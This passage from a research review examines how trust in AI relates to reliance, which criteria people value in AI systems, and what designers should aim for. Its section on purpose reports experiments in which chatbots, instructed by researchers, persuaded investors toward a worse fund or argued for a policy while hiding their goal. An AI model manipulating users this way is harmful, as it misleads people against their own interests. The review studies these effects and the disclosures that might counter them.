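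The groups in this study were much too similar for that. People used the AI's verdict for 52, 58 and 54 per cent of claims, and the researchers found no effect of the explanations on trust. The paper's test statistic implies that the type of explanation accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in use of the AI. Differences between groups could therefore contribute at most about 0.13 (the square root of that share) to the overall correlation, so the published figures cannot all be right.

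A labelling mistake is the most likely cause. The three negative figures average −0.29, the same as the correlation Warren and colleagues report between trust and use of the *evidence*. The figures may therefore describe evidence use, and the 0.425 could still be correct if they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, repeats all four figures.

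The thesis renames what the questionnaire measures from "trust" to "subjective reliance". The questionnaire covers people's intentions as well as their beliefs, and Sun interprets it as essentially measuring reliance. Under that interpretation, the 0.425 measures how well people's stated reliance matches their behaviour. Stated reliance should match behaviour more easily than an attitude would.

Participants rated their trust after making all eight decisions, so some may have inferred their trust from those decisions. Patton cites an old suggestion by Sheridan that depending on something can raise trust in it, because people want to trust what they depend on. Srinivasan and Thomason's design handles this better because it collected each trust rating before the decision it was meant to predict.

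### Do people look less at systems they trust?

People who trust a system might check it less. Researchers can measure checking with an eye tracker, which records how often and how long a person looks at the automation or at the raw data behind it. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and this kind of monitoring, and suggested that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

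There is little evidence for this. The average combines three correlations from two studies, one with 35 people and the other with six. With 35 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.33 in size to pass the usual significance test, and the two from that study are −0.25 and −0.27. Patton also left out a correlation of 0.35 from a study in which people who trusted the aid more looked at *more* information about its advice. Including that study changes the average to −0.14. Patton's reason for leaving it out was sensible, because participants had to click to reveal the information and then make sense of it, which takes more effort than a glance. But an average that a single study of 45 people can halve is not a sound basis for a new measure.

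People also look away for reasons unrelated to trust. Zhang and Yang found that a heavier workload made people look at the automated task less, although their trust did not change. In a study by Karpinsky and colleagues, people under a heavier workload looked at the automation less and also trusted it less, so a researcher who took less looking as a sign of more trust would have been wrong about them.

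The fact-checking study offers somewhat firmer support for a link between distrust and checking, because it had 208 participants. Warren and colleagues report that people with more trust said less often that they had based a decision on the evidence. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". However, the study measured what people said they had used, and did not use an eye tracker to record what they read.

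### Less trust, but the same behaviour

If trust drove reliance, lowering trust should reduce reliance. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) had 26 researchers edit AI-generated text about scientific papers, once with an ordinary interface that cited sources and once with a new tool. The tool broke the AI's answers and the source papers into separate claims, and marked which of the AI's claims the papers supported and what its answers had left out.

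Participants trusted the AI significantly less after using the new tool, but they kept about as much of its text and were about as confident in their edited versions. Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that participants kept relying on the AI to avoid a mentally demanding task. Participants liked the idea of detailed information about each claim, but it cluttered the interface, and they had limited time.

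The study measured reliance by *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn the AI's text into the participant's version, adjusted for length. This is practical for long texts that have no single right answer, but it can miss important corrections. A participant who changes "increased" to "decreased" reverses the meaning of a sentence by changing two characters, while another may rewrite a whole paragraph for style and leave its false claim in place. The study also had only 26 participants, so it could easily have missed a change in editing smaller than about half a standard deviation, though it would probably have detected a larger one.

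Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found the same combination of low trust and high reliance in interviews with eight graduate students in computer science. The students compared explanations of electrical engineering by people and by AI, and talked about where they go for help. They used AI a lot despite doubting its accuracy, because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student who thought AI was terrible at maths still said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". The students trusted teaching assistants' knowledge but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent.

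Eight interviews can show that this combination exists, but not how common it is. The students also described their own reliance, and may have meant something different by it from what an advice task measures. One said that AI makes mistakes but that she could check it privately. Someone who often asks a chatbot questions and checks its answers uses it heavily, but doesn't rely on it in the sense of accepting what it says. The man with the bad back might ask a chatbot about his tablets every week without ever acting on its answer alone.

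### Does measurement error explain the gap?

Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them. A participant may misread a questionnaire item, or switch to the AI's answer on a whim. If researchers know the internal consistency of both measures, they can estimate what the correlation would be without this kind of error:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(consistency of trust × consistency of reliance)

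Trust questionnaires often have a consistency of about 0.9. Suppose measures of reliance have a consistency of only 0.5, because people's decisions vary so much from case to case. Correcting for both changes Patton's average correlation of 0.15 to 0.15 / √(0.9 × 0.5), or 0.22. Trust would then account for about 5 per cent of the consistent differences in reliance between people, up from 2 per cent before the correction.

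The correlation would rise to 0.5 only if the consistency of reliance were 0.1, which would mean people's behaviour in these experiments was mostly random. Random error therefore probably explains only part of the gap. It also doesn't explain why the fact-checking study found a stronger link, unless that study measured reliance much more consistently. With the same assumptions, that study's correlation of 0.425 would rise to 0.63.

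### General attitudes and single decisions

Because a trust questionnaire asks about a system in general, the score should predict a person's average behaviour over many cases better than any single decision. The table shows how much this could matter if the true correlation were 0.5, the questionnaire had a consistency of 0.9, and any two decisions by the same person correlated at only 0.05:

| Decisions observed per person | Consistency of reliance | Correlation a researcher would expect to find |
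|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.43 |

A study that observes one decision per person could therefore find a correlation below Patton's average even if trust mattered a great deal. Observing more decisions should give a much steadier measure, as in two experiments by Musso and Kappes (2023), where participants received advice over 32 and 26 rounds of an investment game with real money. The table also shows why researchers who observe only a few decisions should be slow to conclude that trust is irrelevant to reliance.

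Researchers can also make the question about trust more specific. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that some studies ask how confident people are in the AI's answer to a particular question, while others, including their own, ask about the AI's general ability to help. The specific question should predict a decision better, but it is so close to the decision that a strong correlation would tell researchers little new.

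Participants in an experiment often all use the same system for the same length of time. They have similar grounds for trusting it, so many of the differences in their trust may come from temperament, and Srinivasan and Thomason cite studies in which people's general propensity to trust did not predict how much they relied on AI. In everyday life, people compare good products with bad ones, so their trust could vary more and match their reliance better.

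### Self-confidence

Reliance may depend on the difference between trust and self-confidence, since people who trust an AI may still trust themselves more. Patton ran three experiments in which participants chose when to use automation. In the first, a warehouse task, people with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more. The same held in the second, in which participants had to detect hostile ships. In the third, changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence influenced use, as did how hard people felt they were working.

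Self-confidence could considerably weaken the link between trust and reliance. If reliance depended only on trust minus self-confidence, and the two varied equally and independently, trust would correlate with reliance at 1/√2, or about 0.71. The same measurement error as before would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.47.

Self-confidence would hide more of the effect of trust if people who trust the AI also tend to be confident in themselves. If trust and self-confidence correlated at 0.5, the observed correlation between trust and reliance would be about 0.34. That is still twice Patton's average, so even with measurement error, self-confidence doesn't fully account for the gap under these assumptions.

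Self-confidence is easy to measure in a two-step advice task, because participants can rate how sure they are of their first answer. Researchers could then check whether trust predicts switching among people who are equally unsure. If it does, the overall correlation would be low partly because some participants had little need for advice.

Comfort with handing over a task may also influence reliance. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* describes conflicting evidence on delegation, including one finding that trust is a main reason people delegate and another that comfort with delegating contributes more than trust to how skilfully people work with AI agents.

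*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) points out that much of the research on trust and reliance concerns tasks such as classifying images or operating self-driving vehicles. The relationship between trust and reliance may therefore differ when people give office work to an agent.

### Effort and lack of alternatives

Patton expected a heavy workload to make people rely on automation whether or not they trusted it. Only three usable studies had measured both trust and reliance under different workloads, and their results were mixed. Chien and colleagues found that people trusted an aid more and acted on its alarms more under a heavy workload, but relied most on the absence of an alarm under a light one. Zhang and Yang found no effect of workload on either trust or reliance.

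There is better evidence that the task can change reliance without changing trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* cites experiments in which a task's complexity and uncertainty significantly affected how much people relied on AI, but not how much they trusted it. This fits the behaviour of the researchers who edited AI-generated text. They had become more suspicious of the AI, but acting on that suspicion would have meant going back to the papers.

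Stated trust may also differ from reliance when people have few alternatives. Hoff and Bashir, whose theory Patton discusses, argue that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have little freedom to decide or can't judge how much the automation is helping them. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) adds that people may use a technology because it is convenient, their employer requires it, or switching to another product is difficult.

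Researchers could test this explanation in the painkiller task by having all participants rate their trust in the chatbot but letting only half ask a pharmacist for free. If a lack of alternatives weakens the link between trust and reliance, trust should predict reliance better among those who can ask the pharmacist. A similar experiment could vary effort by making the chatbot's answers quick or slow to check.

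### What surveys of trust and use can show

Surveys seem to show a wide gap between trust and use outside the laboratory. *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* (Morga, August 2026) reported that another 70 per cent don't trust it. *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools* (Revell, 2026) put the share who use AI for financial guidance at 18 per cent, and reported lower confidence in it than in human advisers.

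Those percentages don't show that people use AI they distrust. If 20 per cent of people use AI and 70 per cent distrust it, the distrustful people could include every user or none of them. If no users distrust it, the correlation between using AI and not distrusting it is 0.76, higher than any in Patton's list. If all users distrust it, the correlation is −0.33. The word "another" in Morga's headline suggests that the two groups are separate, in which case trust and use match rather well.

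To measure the gap between stated trust and reliance, a survey has to record how many of the AI's users say they distrust it and what they use it for. Someone who asks a chatbot what a bond is and someone who moves her pension on its advice both use AI for financial guidance, but the first has much less to lose if the answer is wrong.

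## Which criteria matter most, and to whom?

Someone may distrust an AI adviser because it makes mistakes, because its reasoning is hidden, or because a bank runs it. A developer would have to do something different in each case to deserve that person's trust. Researchers disagree about which concern should come first, and the public's apparent views depend heavily on how researchers ask.

### The case for each criterion

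The philosopher Alex John London puts reliability first. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies people's moods. Medical theories have often turned out to be wrong, so he thinks a careful test of whether a treatment works is better evidence than a convincing account of why it should, and he applies the same standard to AI.

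In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that explanations can give false comfort. A heat map can show which part of an X-ray influenced a model, but not whether the model used that part sensibly. They would rather developers tested their systems thoroughly, including on patients from other hospitals.

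However, test results are a poor guide to situations that the tests left out. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) describe this risk using legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt", which builds up when people use answers they don't understand. For example, a drug that works well by itself may have dangerous side effects when combined with another, and doctors who don't know how it works may not foresee them.

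The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin puts understanding first. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), she argues for models that people can read, such as a short list of rules. An explanation added to a black box afterwards must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model could replace it. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It uses more than a hundred inputs, and a typing error in one could affect someone's freedom without anybody noticing. A few rules based on age and criminal record predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS does.

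People who can see how a model works can also find and correct its faults. The Next Web (2020) quotes an argument that, in such cases, "more interpretability leads to better overall accuracy, not worse". Rudin's case is strongest for decisions based on tables of facts, such as criminal records, and weaker for chatbots, which nobody knows how to write as a short list of rules.

Defenders of a legal right to explanation rank explanation highly for a different reason. A bank may be able to show that its loan model is right 95 per cent of the time, but a rejected applicant can't tell from that figure whether the model was right about her. She needs to know why the bank refused her if she wants to spot a wrong income figure or contest the decision.

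A system can also be accurate and give clear reasons while serving somebody else's interests. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, an experiment at the University of Bayreuth, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) used a chatbot to advise people on a choice between two funds. When asked directly, the underlying model correctly identified the better fund in 99 per cent of 1,000 test cases. When the researchers instructed it to promote the worse fund, it persuaded many people to choose that fund, usually with arguments about fees. Those people could not have known from the test score or the arguments that the chatbot was promoting the worse fund. In the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), Herweg says that what ultimately matters is the objectives built into a system and the economic interests behind it.

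Someone who puts reliability first could rightly reply that the researchers should have tested the chatbot with its instructions in place. But a bank could change the instructions after the test, so somebody would have to be able to check what the bank does and hold it responsible. People who put purpose and accountability first are asking for that oversight.

### Ratings and forced trade-offs

The simplest way to find out what people value is to ask them to rate each criterion, but ratings don't force participants to choose between criteria, so they can call every one essential. In the survey reported in *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026), most participants rated accuracy as essential, and over a quarter rated it essential that an AI make decisions much as they would.

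Nussberger and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 people in total, using both ratings and trade-offs. In two of them, representative samples of 258 people in the United States and 246 in the United Kingdom rated how important it was for AI to be understandable in various uses, "even if it performs accurately". The average ratings were 3.70 and 3.68 out of 5, where 3 meant "moderately important". Ratings were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. In another study, 261 people rated how important explanations were for AI models with accuracies between 60 and 90 per cent. Ratings were slightly lower for the more accurate models, but the average never fell below 3.7.

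The researchers then asked a representative sample of 1,344 Americans to move a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. On average, they modestly favoured accuracy. The published test statistic implies that the average answer was about 0.23 standard deviations from the neutral point. If the answers were normally distributed, roughly 59 per cent of them would be on the accuracy side.

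High stakes made people value explanations more when they rated them separately, and moved their slider answers further towards accuracy, though by only 0.06 standard deviations. These results are compatible because when the stakes are high, a mistake matters more and so does knowing the reason for it.

The slider is also a rather crude measure. An AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well it explains itself, so leaning away from it doesn't show whether people would give up explanations to raise accuracy from 90 to 92 per cent. Nussberger and colleagues note that their instructions may also have made accuracy sound especially attractive by defining it as making fewer mistakes.

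People who have time to discuss the question still favour accuracy over explanations in medicine, but not in every field. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) reports on two five-day citizens' juries in the UK with 36 members in total. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, between 86 and 92 per cent of jurors preferred the more accurate system in healthcare. Outside healthcare, the jurors valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. They considered explanations crucial for fairness in criminal justice, and thought they would help people learn from decisions and find biases.

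Even questions that sound similar can produce different rankings. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, patients said they trusted a doctor working alone the most and a doctor using AI the least. But when asked which arrangement they preferred, they chose a doctor using a conventional risk score.

### Choice experiments

In a *choice experiment*, also called a conjoint experiment, participants repeatedly choose between two imaginary systems with randomly varied features. Researchers then calculate how much each feature raises the chance that people choose a system, averaged over the other features.

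In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026), 1,919 American job seekers each made eight such choices between hiring systems. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026), 3,000 American adults each made six choices between visits to a clinic where an AI would diagnose a rash.

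| Change to the system | Rise in the chance that people choose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **Hiring** | |
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, not 30% | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |
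| **Diagnosis** | |
| Better than a specialist, not worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| As good as a specialist, not worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| A clinician is present | 18.4 |
| Training data represent the US population | 11.9 |
| The Food and Drug Administration has approved the AI | 11.1 |
| The Mayo Clinic has certified the AI | 11.1 |
| The local hospital has certified the AI | 7.8 |

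Performance has the largest effect in both experiments, partly because the researchers varied it so widely. In the diagnosis experiment, going from "as good as a specialist" to "better than a specialist" adds only 7.7 points (32.5 − 24.8), less than a clinician's presence or Food and Drug Administration approval adds. The experiments also do not measure the effect of features that the researchers left out, such as explanations in the study by Bracic and colleagues.

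Many choice experiments report *relative importance*, which makes this problem harder to see:

relative importance = difference between a feature's best and worst levels / sum of these differences for all features

For the hiring experiment, this formula gives the error rate an importance of about 27 per cent. If the researchers had varied the error rate only between 10 and 15 per cent, and each percentage point mattered equally, its importance would have been about 8 per cent, even though the job seekers cared just as much about errors.

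Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2025), 596 people in Singapore considered six features of medical AI. Responsibility had an importance of 31.5 per cent, explainability 27.7 per cent and testing for discrimination 15.9 per cent. The other three, including the quality of the AI's suggestions, shared the remaining 25 per cent. Participants particularly wanted doctors to remain responsible for treatment. The study provides some of the best evidence for putting accountability first, but the ranking might have been different if one of the options had been dangerously inaccurate. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a dermatology survey in which patients also put explainability (26.6 per cent) above accuracy (20.6 per cent). It treats the contrast with the citizens' juries as a sign that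 preferences depend on context, though some of the contrast could come from the different methods.

Effectiveness usually matters most to people in choice experiments. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 studies and found that it was the most important feature in 17 of 30 uses of AI. The way a system presents information was the least important in nine uses, even though researchers often asked about it.

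### What predicts trust

Meta-analyses combine studies that measure trust as the outcome, so participants don't have to say which criteria they value. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), by Schaefer and colleagues, found that trust had an average correlation of 0.41 with characteristics of the automation and 0.16 with characteristics of the person, which would account for about 17 and 3 per cent of the variation in trust. In studies that compared groups, however, both kinds of characteristics had almost the same effect (0.53 and 0.49 standard deviations). Too few studies examined the surroundings in which people use automation for an average to be calculated, so the analysis provides little evidence about the organisation behind a system.

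These broad categories don't show whether reliability matters more than explanations. The average correlation of 0.20 that Atf and Lewis found for explainability isn't directly comparable with 0.41, because the two figures come from different systems and studies. Effects in experiments also depend on how much the researchers changed each property, as they do in choice experiments.

Kaplan, Kessler, Brill and colleagues found in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that reliability predicted trust in AI. So did anthropomorphism, or how humanlike the AI seems, and some other factors that have no bearing on how well it performs. A criterion can therefore strongly predict trust and still be a bad reason to trust a system. In *Trust in AI* (2021), a talk to the US National Academies, co-author Peter Hancock called the rigorous research "threadbare" and warned that people could use the team's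 model to increase trust "even in malevolent systems".

### Does concern about purpose change behaviour?

If people care whose interests a system serves, they should follow its advice less when they learn that its owner profits from their choice. The Bayreuth experiment tested this with money at stake.

Participants playing investors decided how much to put into an index fund in each of six periods, then chose between two providers. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9 per cent at the end, while the other charged 6 units and 3 per cent. Someone who invests 50 units each time keeps (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 units per purchase with the first provider and (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7 with the second, before any gains or losses. Someone who invests 100 keeps 89.2 and 91.2. So for any given amount, one provider is better, but it takes some arithmetic to see which.

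Some investors had no advice, and others talked to a chatbot that the researchers had told to promote one of the two providers. The chatbot appeared either as a neutral adviser or as the investor's bank. In the bank version, investors knew that another participant, playing the bank, received a bonus based on their choice. In another group, investors had human advisers without professional experience and knew that these advisers earned a commission.

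| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without advice, 63.7 per cent chose the better fund. There were 300 investors without advice and 600 for each source of advice.

Disclosing the bank's interest had no detectable effect. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, disclosure reduced its harmful influence by 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4. The true effect could plausibly be as large as 9 points, well short of the 15 or so needed to halve that influence. Investors followed the human advisers less than the bank's chatbot, but this doesn't show that disclosure works for humans, because the study had no group with a human adviser who had nothing to gain.

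Greubel and colleagues did not tell investors how large the bonus was or which fund would trigger it. An investor who knows only that the bank might profit can't tell whether its advice is good, and in this experiment the advice was good about half the time. The result is therefore strong evidence against vague disclosures, but weaker evidence that people don't care about a system's purpose.

A more specific label did not help much in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were "sponsored". When a chatbot only placed these books first, 26.8 per cent of people chose one. When it tried to persuade them, 61.2 per cent did. A warning and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book lowered this to 55.5 per cent, a difference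 that could be due to chance. The published standard errors suggest that the label's true effect could be as large as 12 points, which is still less than half of the 34 points that the chatbot's persuasion added. But sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, so people who ignored the label may not have lost anything.

Disclosure reduced a chatbot's influence much more when it revealed the chatbot's instructions. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. With no label, the conversation raised support for the policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A label saying that an AI had generated the content made no meaningful difference (13.1 points), probably because almost everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Support rose by only 6.3 points in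 a third group, which also saw the position the chatbot would argue for, its method of persuasion and its instruction to hide its goal. This group also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it.

Concern about purpose can change how people respond, at least when they learn what the system is meant to make them do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed several things at once, so the instruction to hide the goal may be what made people wary. They also measured opinions, while the other two experiments measured choices with real consequences. Researchers could repeat the fund experiment with a notice that reads "The bank earns a bonus if you choose this fund, and told the chatbot to recommend it". If investors still followed the advice, the case for relying on disclosure would look much weaker.

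### Users, clinicians, applicants and regulators

Most of this evidence comes from the general public. Of the 27 studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, 16 were of the general public, seven of health professionals and five of patients (one study covered two groups). Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues observe that researchers know little about how the risks of AI differ between the groups it affects.

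Clinicians can often check an AI's answer themselves, but they have little time. In interviews for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, most clinicians who read electrocardiograms didn't particularly need to understand an algorithm as long as it was highly accurate. One said, "I actually want to know less", explaining that clinicians were already overwhelmed. A few wanted explanations to learn where an algorithm was weak.

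Explanations matter more to clinicians when a recommendation is unfamiliar or they have to justify it to a patient. *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* reports interviews with 20 professionals about patients with several long-term conditions. Sixteen insisted on a simple interface that works with existing records, while nine said they would be more confident if the AI explained its recommendation. For example, a doctor choosing an antidepressant for a patient who takes aspirin would want to see how the AI had weighed the risk of bleeding. The citizens' jury study suggests that professionals may overestimate how much the public values explanations in healthcare.

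People who are subject to a decision are in a different position from both. A job applicant can't ignore the system that rejects her the way the man with the bad back can ignore his chatbot. In the hiring experiment, the value applicants placed on an appeal changed by less than 3 percentage points as wrongful rejections rose from 10 to 30 per cent. This suggests that they didn't want appeals only to correct mistakes, since they would then have valued them more when the system made more mistakes.

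Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that applicants partly value procedures for their own sake, perhaps because being able to object is a mark of respect. But applicants may also have doubted that appeals would work at a company whose system makes so many mistakes. They were told only that a human would review rejections on request, not how often appeals would succeed.

Job applicants also cared a great deal about having a human make the decision, whereas a loan experiment by Yurrita and colleagues found no evidence that human oversight affected fairness ratings. The loan experiment described a human supervising the system, while the hiring experiment specified who made the decision. A law that only requires a human supervisor may therefore not give job applicants what they want.

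Regulators have to protect all of these groups, and their laws prioritize different criteria. The EU's data protection law gives people a qualified right to human intervention and to contest fully automated decisions. The AI Act will require human oversight of hiring systems. New York City requires a bias audit, the feature that job seekers valued least. The audit can still be worth requiring, because applicants can't detect bias from their own results alone.

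Financial regulators already require more than disclosure. Under EU rules on investment advice, a firm must act in its clients' best interests and may not reward staff for recommending one product when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to clarify that a firm also may not program an AI system to recommend the less suitable product. They also propose a check that would stop a chatbot from recommending a fund if an equivalent one always pays more. This check would have blocked the bad advice in their experiment, regardless of what the investors thought of the bank.

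### Which disagreements can evidence settle?

London and Rudin disagree partly about facts. Researchers can test whether a readable model predicts as well as a black box on a given task, and it may do so for reoffending but not for X-rays. Where it does, nobody has to choose between accuracy and explanation. Nussberger and colleagues told participants that more accurate AI is often less explainable, so their slider measured what people would give up if that were true.

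Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply for jobs. One hiring system wrongly rejects 100 of them and allows no appeal. Another wrongly rejects 150, but half of those appeal and 60 per cent of the appeals succeed. That reverses 45 of the rejections and leaves 105 people wrongly rejected. People could agree on these figures and still disagree about whether the chance to appeal justifies five more wrongful rejections. How many people appeal, and how often they succeed, are questions of fact. If 80 per cent of appeals succeeded, only 90 people would remain wrongly rejected, and the second system would also be more accurate.

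At 60 per cent, the second system wrongly rejects five more people, but everyone it rejects can challenge the decision. Someone who wants as few wrongful rejections as possible will choose the first system, while someone who thinks people are entitled to challenge a decision about their livelihood may choose the second. A larger study would not show that either is mistaken. A regulator can use surveys to find out how many applicants share each view, but still has to decide how much weight to give the minority and whether the right to appeal should depend on how many people support it.

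## Should designers aim to raise trust?

A designer who knows which criteria people care about still has to choose a goal. She might want users to trust the system and use it more, or to doubt it and check its answers. Whether a change to the system counts as a success can depend on which goal she chose.

| Goal | What counts as success | In the painkiller case |
|---|---|---|
| More trust and adoption | More people trust the system and use it | The man asks the chatbot again next week |
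| Calibrated trust | People's trust matches how good the system is | He knows that it gets one drug question in ten wrong |
| A trustworthy system | The system and those who run it deserve trust, whatever users feel | It gets fewer drug questions wrong |
| Checking and healthy distrust | People question the output and catch its errors | He asks a pharmacist before acting on a doubtful answer |
| No talk of "trusting" machines | People treat the system as a tool and hold its makers responsible | He blames the company for a bad answer, not the chatbot |

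### More trust and more use

*Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (2024) supports the first goal, arguing that engineers should build digital systems in a way that will "increase the human confidence in these systems and facilitate the human acceptance". It also calls for transparency and better testing, so it doesn't endorse raising trust by any means available.

People who reject a good system lose its benefits. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that users may distrust highly capable AI even when it outperforms people.

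However, a company can also raise trust without improving its product. The misleading explanations that Lakkaraju and Bastani tested raised trust by hiding a model's bias. Designers could aim to raise trust only in good systems, but then a rise in trust would not be enough to show success. They would also have to know how good the system is, which brings this aim close to the goal of calibration.

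### Does a warm or humanlike manner raise trust?

One way to raise trust is to make a chatbot friendlier. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested this with 407 people in the UK. Participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier and experts who wanted the city to set money aside for the project's risks. They decided whether to approve this budget, talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again.

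The assistant always used the same arguments, but presented them in one of four styles. A warm version praised participants' questions and added emojis. A personalised version explained its points with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. A third version did both, and a neutral one did neither.

Participants noticed these differences, but neither warmth nor personalisation significantly changed their trust in the assistant. Their decisions also differed little between versions. In each version, between 54 and 60 per cent of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Only about 70 people per version had first approved it, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points.

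The assistant's manner did affect people's confidence in the experts. The neutral assistant reduced it the most, though the version that was both warm and personalised was about as persuasive. Warmth or personalisation alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have looked like attempts to persuade.

A designer who removes the emojis from her chatbot therefore shouldn't expect people to rely on it less. It is unclear whether participants relied on this assistant too much, because the budget question had no correct answer. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered the budget without an AI, so some participants might have changed their minds anyway.

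Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used the trust game described earlier to test chatbots that differed in how humanlike they were. The most humanlike chatbot had a human name and icon, wrote informally, varied its response speed, showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least humanlike one used the same underlying model but had a robot icon and kept to the facts.

People rated the first chatbot 0.39 points more humanlike than the second on a five-point scale, and engaged with it more. But the amounts they entrusted to the two differed by only 0.002 standard deviations, and the experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.2.

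Self-reported trust varied more between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in AI after talking to a more humanlike chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust when the chatbot had humanlike design features but no added warmth. These comparisons were exploratory, with about 100 people per chatbot version in each country. The conversations were about everyday topics such as food, and people might react differently when asking about medicines.

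The Brazilian result suggests that stated trust can rise with no change in the system's reliability. That would be a success under the first goal, but Jacovi and colleagues would call the extra trust unwarranted. A humanlike manner also doesn't dependably raise trust. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think this may be because it didn't change how people rated the chatbot's competence and intelligence.

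### Calibrated trust

People who want calibrated trust would count a fall in trust as a success if users had trusted the system too much. Mehrotra and colleagues hope that users with appropriate trust will be aware of a system's potential and its limits, and so avoid misuse and disuse. They trace the idea to Muir's 1987 model for calibrating trust in decision aids.

Designers also have to ask what users should calibrate their trust to. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* separates trust in an assistant's competence from trust in its alignment, which is roughly the expectation that it will act in the user's interests. The distinction also applies to trust in developers. In the Bayreuth experiment, the chatbot that promoted the worse fund was competent but did not act in investors' interests.

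Calibration is an incomplete goal because users' trust can be perfectly calibrated even when the system is bad, as when all of a chatbot's users know that it gets half their drug questions wrong. Better calibration may also leave behaviour unchanged. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

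A defender of calibrated trust can reply that users who have it at least know which tasks to keep away from the system. Others make behaviour the goal instead of trust. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers to find designs that promote appropriate reliance on generative AI. The review reports that explanations meant to help users verify answers, first-person expressions of uncertainty and an AI's criticism of its own answers can all help reduce over-reliance.

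### A trustworthy system, whatever users feel

A designer can also work on the system without trying to change how users feel about it. Atf and Lewis put lasting trustworthiness above immediate trust. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* calls for work on the design of the assistant, the practices of the organisation behind it, and oversight by third parties. Users may not see the organisation's practices or the outside oversight, so these may improve a system without affecting its trust ratings.

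Aiming to make a system more trustworthy, instead of more trusted, has an advantage for people who can't judge the system or opt out of it. For example, a job applicant's opinion of a hiring algorithm doesn't protect her from being wrongly rejected, but lowering the algorithm's error rate might.

It also has a weakness, because a system can pass every test and still do harm through the way people use it, and a good system may help nobody because people don't use it. The designer can address the harm by treating predictable misuse as a fault in the system. A trustworthy chatbot would then ask users about their other medicines before answering a drug question. To address the lack of use, the designer would have to give people some reason to use the system, and then their trust matters again.

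### Trust enforcement and trust empowerment

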